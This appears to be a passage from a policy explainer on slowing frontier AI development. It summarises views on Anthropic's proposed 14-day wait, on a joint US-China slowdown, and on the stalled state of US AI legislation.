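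Anthropic has said it will try a 14-day wait, which Gould and Bostock estimate would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the industry to someone driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He thinks Amodei is offering to slow to 85 when the driver needs to stop. Mowshowitz objects to Anthropic's whole strategy of staying near the front to set a good example, because it also encourages other companies to race.

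Lifland thinks making superintelligence safe would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, so the two countries would have to slow down together. He would pause AI research now and try to negotiate. If the talks failed, he would resume as slowly as possible without letting China win. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the United States could start slowing down alone, because Chinese developers learn so much from American ones that they would slow down too. This is plausible while Chinese developers are behind, but the effect would shrink as they caught up.

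None of this is law yet. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that AI legislation has largely stalled in the United States, where President Trump has dismissed calls for regulation. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and may pass a bill, but the White House could still oppose it.
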